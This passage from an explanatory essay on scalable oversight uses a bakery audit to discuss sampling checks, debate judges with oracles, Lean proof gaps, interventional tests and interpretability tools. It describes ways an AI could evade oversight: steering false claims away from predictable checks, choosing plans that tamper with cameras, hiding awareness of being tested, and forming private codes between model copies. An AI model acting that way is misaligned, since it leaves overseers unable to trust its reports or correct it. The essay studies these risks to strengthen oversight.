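If all 60 claims are true, she can be fairly confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the report is false. That may not be good enough, because a single false claim can matter more than all the others. Suppose the books list 2,000 payments that add up to £240,000, and the only false one is for £12,000. A random sample of 60 payments would include it 3 per cent of the time. Auditors deal with this by drawing pounds at random instead of payments. If she draws 60 of the 240,000 pounds and checks the payment each belongs to, she will catch the false payment about 95 per cent of the time, because it makes up 5 per cent of the money.

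These figures assume that a check would expose any false claim she drew. If she could expose only half of the false claims, her 60 checks would find an error 78 per cent of the time. If the false claims all concerned cash sales that left no record, she would never find one, however many claims she checked. When she draws a claim that she can't check, she should record it as unchecked and not replace it with an easier one. If 6 of her 60 claims are like this, she can't check roughly a tenth of the report, and she can't learn from the other 54 checks how much of that tenth is true.

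Drawing claims from the report won't reveal sales the AI left out, because the report contains no claims about them. To find missing sales, she has to start from outside the report, perhaps by asking people leaving the shop for their receipts and then looking for those sales in the books.

If the AI chooses which 60 claims she checks, the figure of 95 per cent no longer holds. Her chance of finding an error could be zero, and she can't calculate it without knowing how the AI chose. Even if she chooses the claims herself, the AI may be able to predict which ones she will check. If she always checks payments above £5,000, it can make its false claims about smaller payments. She should draw her sample at random, and only after the AI has handed over the report and can no longer change it.

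When a system makes many decisions in a row, its overseers can also become stricter after each bad outcome. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that this lets weak overseers hold a stronger system's rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target, as long as someone observes the loss from each action afterwards.

### When checking makes a judge worse

One more free check can make a real judge do worse, although a judge who gave every result its proper weight could not expect it to. In a small experiment, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write descriptions of three imaginary continents, along with 106 questions about their politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the descriptions and debated, one arguing for a right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge had not read the descriptions, but it could ask an oracle,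 another copy of Llama with access to the text, whether the text supported a debater's claim.

| Checks the judge could make | Liar's wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Liar's wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Each percentage comes from 318 debates, except with 20 checks, where the researcher ran only 39. For the larger judge, one check raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28, too large a rise to be explained by chance. The smaller judge's results are less clear.

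The researcher then read debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60 per cent of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected the statement. One question was whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In about 80 per cent of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and counted the oracle's confirmation in the liar's favour.

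A made-up example shows how an honest but imperfect check can do this much damage. Suppose a judge is 98 per cent sure that a debater is honest, and asks the oracle about one of the debater's statements. The oracle rejects 10 per cent of an honest debater's statements, because of awkward wording, and only 50 per cent of a liar's, because liars also say true things. A rejection is 5 times as likely if the debater is lying, so it should lower the odds of honesty from 49 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the judge should still side with the debater. If the judge instead treats every rejection as proof of lying, its error rate will rise from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent.

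A better oracle would have prevented some of these mistakes, and a stronger judge would probably have made fewer. In the earlier reading tests with verified quotations, the judge didn't have to decide what to check or work out what the result meant, which may be one reason the quotations helped.

It is also surprising that the larger judge, without any checks, was right 98 per cent of the time about places that didn't exist, when people who judged debates about unseen detective stories did no better than guessing. The liars may have been bad at lying. In the one question the researcher gives in full, the right answer includes a date and a percentage from the description and the wrong answer has no figures, so a judge could have done well by preferring the more specific answer. A liar that invented figures would remove this clue. The researcher lists more effective dishonest strategies as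 something still to test.

### What a proof checker can't check

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all the checking. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the rules of logic, if someone has written the proof as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

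Lean checks only the code, so it is a kind of text-only overseer. It can be so reliable because whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on how the statements relate to each other. Lean could likewise confirm that the bakery's total follows from the entries, but not that the entries are true. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

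Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement would then be false, and they would discover the mistake when they couldn't prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If they required positive numbers but accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, because cⁿ would always be smaller than aⁿ. Lean would accept a short proof, and a careless reader might believe that it had verified Fermat's theorem.

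OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, shows why this matters. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. As Xena points out, OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

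OpenAI's work of December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar gap between the papers and the Lean code. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in its six papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof doesn't establish.

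Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but a person can read the theorem in a few seconds. Other theorems are harder to state. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. To be sure what Axiom had proved, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

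The post's best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is a fairly good argument from coherence. If a definition on the list were wrong, the list would probably leave out a group that exists, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove, such as defining "simple" so narrowly that some groups no longer had to be on the list, so a person still has to read that definition.

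### Testing an explanation by acting on it

The overseer can't use a proof checker to find out why bread sales fell in August, but she can test an explanation by changing something and seeing whether the predicted effect follows. She has to test the right prediction, because a change can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Chacón Sartori measured how often this happens. In one task, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. In the other, it tried to improve the training of a neural network by adjusting 24 settings. Each trial had ten rounds. In each round, the language model explained what was holding back performance and then made a change. He recorded how often the change improved the result and how often the explanation matched the measurements.

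| Task | Changes that worked | Explanations that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one trial, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which are delays while the processor fetches data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the share of cache misses stayed between 22.17 and 22.18 per cent. Someone who measured only the speed would have thought the model's explanation was confirmed. In the training task, the model once correctly blamed a new setting for making the training unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error score from 0.77 to 1.17.

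In the first task, the share of changes that worked was 31 percentage points higher than the share of explanations that matched. In the second task, it was 30 points lower. The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 33 to 91, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size. Chacón Sartori adds that the percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can match an explanation by coincidence. He suggests that explanations did better in training because the model could observe the relevant causes more directly there, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

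He treated coherence as constant rather than measuring it, because the output format required the model to present every explanation as an orderly chain from observation to action. The experiment therefore can't show whether the more coherent explanations were more often right. But explanations in the same orderly form matched the measurements 41 per cent of the time in one task and 90 per cent in the other. An overseer who judged only their form could not have known which rate to expect.

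For the bakery, suppose the AI's explanation is that sales fell in August because the shop had begun opening an hour later. If the owner goes back to the old hours in September and sales recover, the explanation may be right, or his customers may just have come back from holiday. A better test is to toss a coin every evening to decide when to open the next morning, and compare sales on early and late days after a few weeks. The early days should bring in more money if the late opening was to blame, and about the same if it was the holidays. Neither the AI nor the owner can arrange the result by choosing favourable days.

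### When every camera shows a full till

Measurements can also mislead, and a capable system may be able to make them do so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use it to search for plans whose predicted results look good to them. Some of these plans may tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is happening.

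Suppose the bakery's owner has such a model search 1,000 plans for protecting the till. Ten would keep the money safe, and 40 would leave the camera showing a full till even if a thief had emptied it. The other 950 produce footage that looks bad. The owner sees 50 perfect recordings, and if he picks one at random, he has an 80 per cent chance of choosing a plan that tampers with the camera. Watching the footage again won't help, because the plans were selected for good footage. They would produce it whether or not the money was there, so in the terms used for witnesses, its likelihood ratio is 1. The camera is still useful against ordinary thieves, who don't plan around it so well.

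This case is worse than the sealed-off system of beliefs in the isolation objection, because the owner does receive observations. He may satisfy BonJour's Observation Requirement, since cameras have been reliable in the past and he believes they are. More sensors would help if the plans didn't account for them, and an unannounced visit to count the money would help even more. But a model that has learned to predict the new sensors can find plans that defeat those too, and in the worst case nothing the owner could measure would reveal what had happened.

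Unlike the victim of a deceiving demon, the owner has another source of information, the model that predicts the footage. To predict it correctly, the model may well have to represent any tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the model to report the information it has about events the cameras don't show.

The owner can ask the model questions and reward right answers, but only when he knows the answers himself. The model could earn full reward either by reporting what happened or by working out what the owner would conclude from the sensors and reporting that. These two policies give different answers only when the sensors mislead him, and then he will reward the wrong answer. He could tamper with the camera himself on some days, so that he knew the truth, and reward the model for reporting it. This would stop the model from just repeating what the footage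 showed, but the model might learn to report only the kinds of tampering that he can stage or discover.

### Reading a model's internal states

An overseer could also read the answer from the model's activations, without relying on what the model writes. This has become more urgent as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

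*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary English. It trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher their reward. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this.

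The training method has a weakness familiar from Schlick, because it rewards a description only for how well the other copy can reconstruct the activation from it. If both copies came to use "rye" for white bread and "white" for rye, they could reconstruct every activation perfectly and mislead everyone else. Both copies start with the ordinary meanings of words, which makes such a private code less likely, but nothing in the reward explicitly favours accurate descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. They also tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew the right answer. AI agents with the tool investigated this model more successfully than agents without it.

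Lindsey writes that translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. But his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. The team has also put work that can improve safety within about 18 months ahead of its older aim of completely explaining a network's mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and his co-authors, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers have a poor understanding of the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

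Even a perfect reading of the activations would only show what the model represents. If the bakery's AI has misread an invoice, its activations will contain the misreading. They may also contain what the owner believes or what an accountant would say, and a tool could pick up either one instead of the AI's own view, as the probes in the Alice experiment did. Reading the activations is therefore most useful when the AI's own view is correct and the overseer needs to check whether the AI has reported it.

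The overseer can learn how far to trust such a tool by trying it on the 60 claims she has already checked. If it flags the false ones and passes the true ones, she has some reason to use it on the rest of the report, which she has no time to check herself. But if the report's false claims are all about cash sales, which she couldn't check, she will be relying on the tool for a kind of claim she has never been able to test it on.
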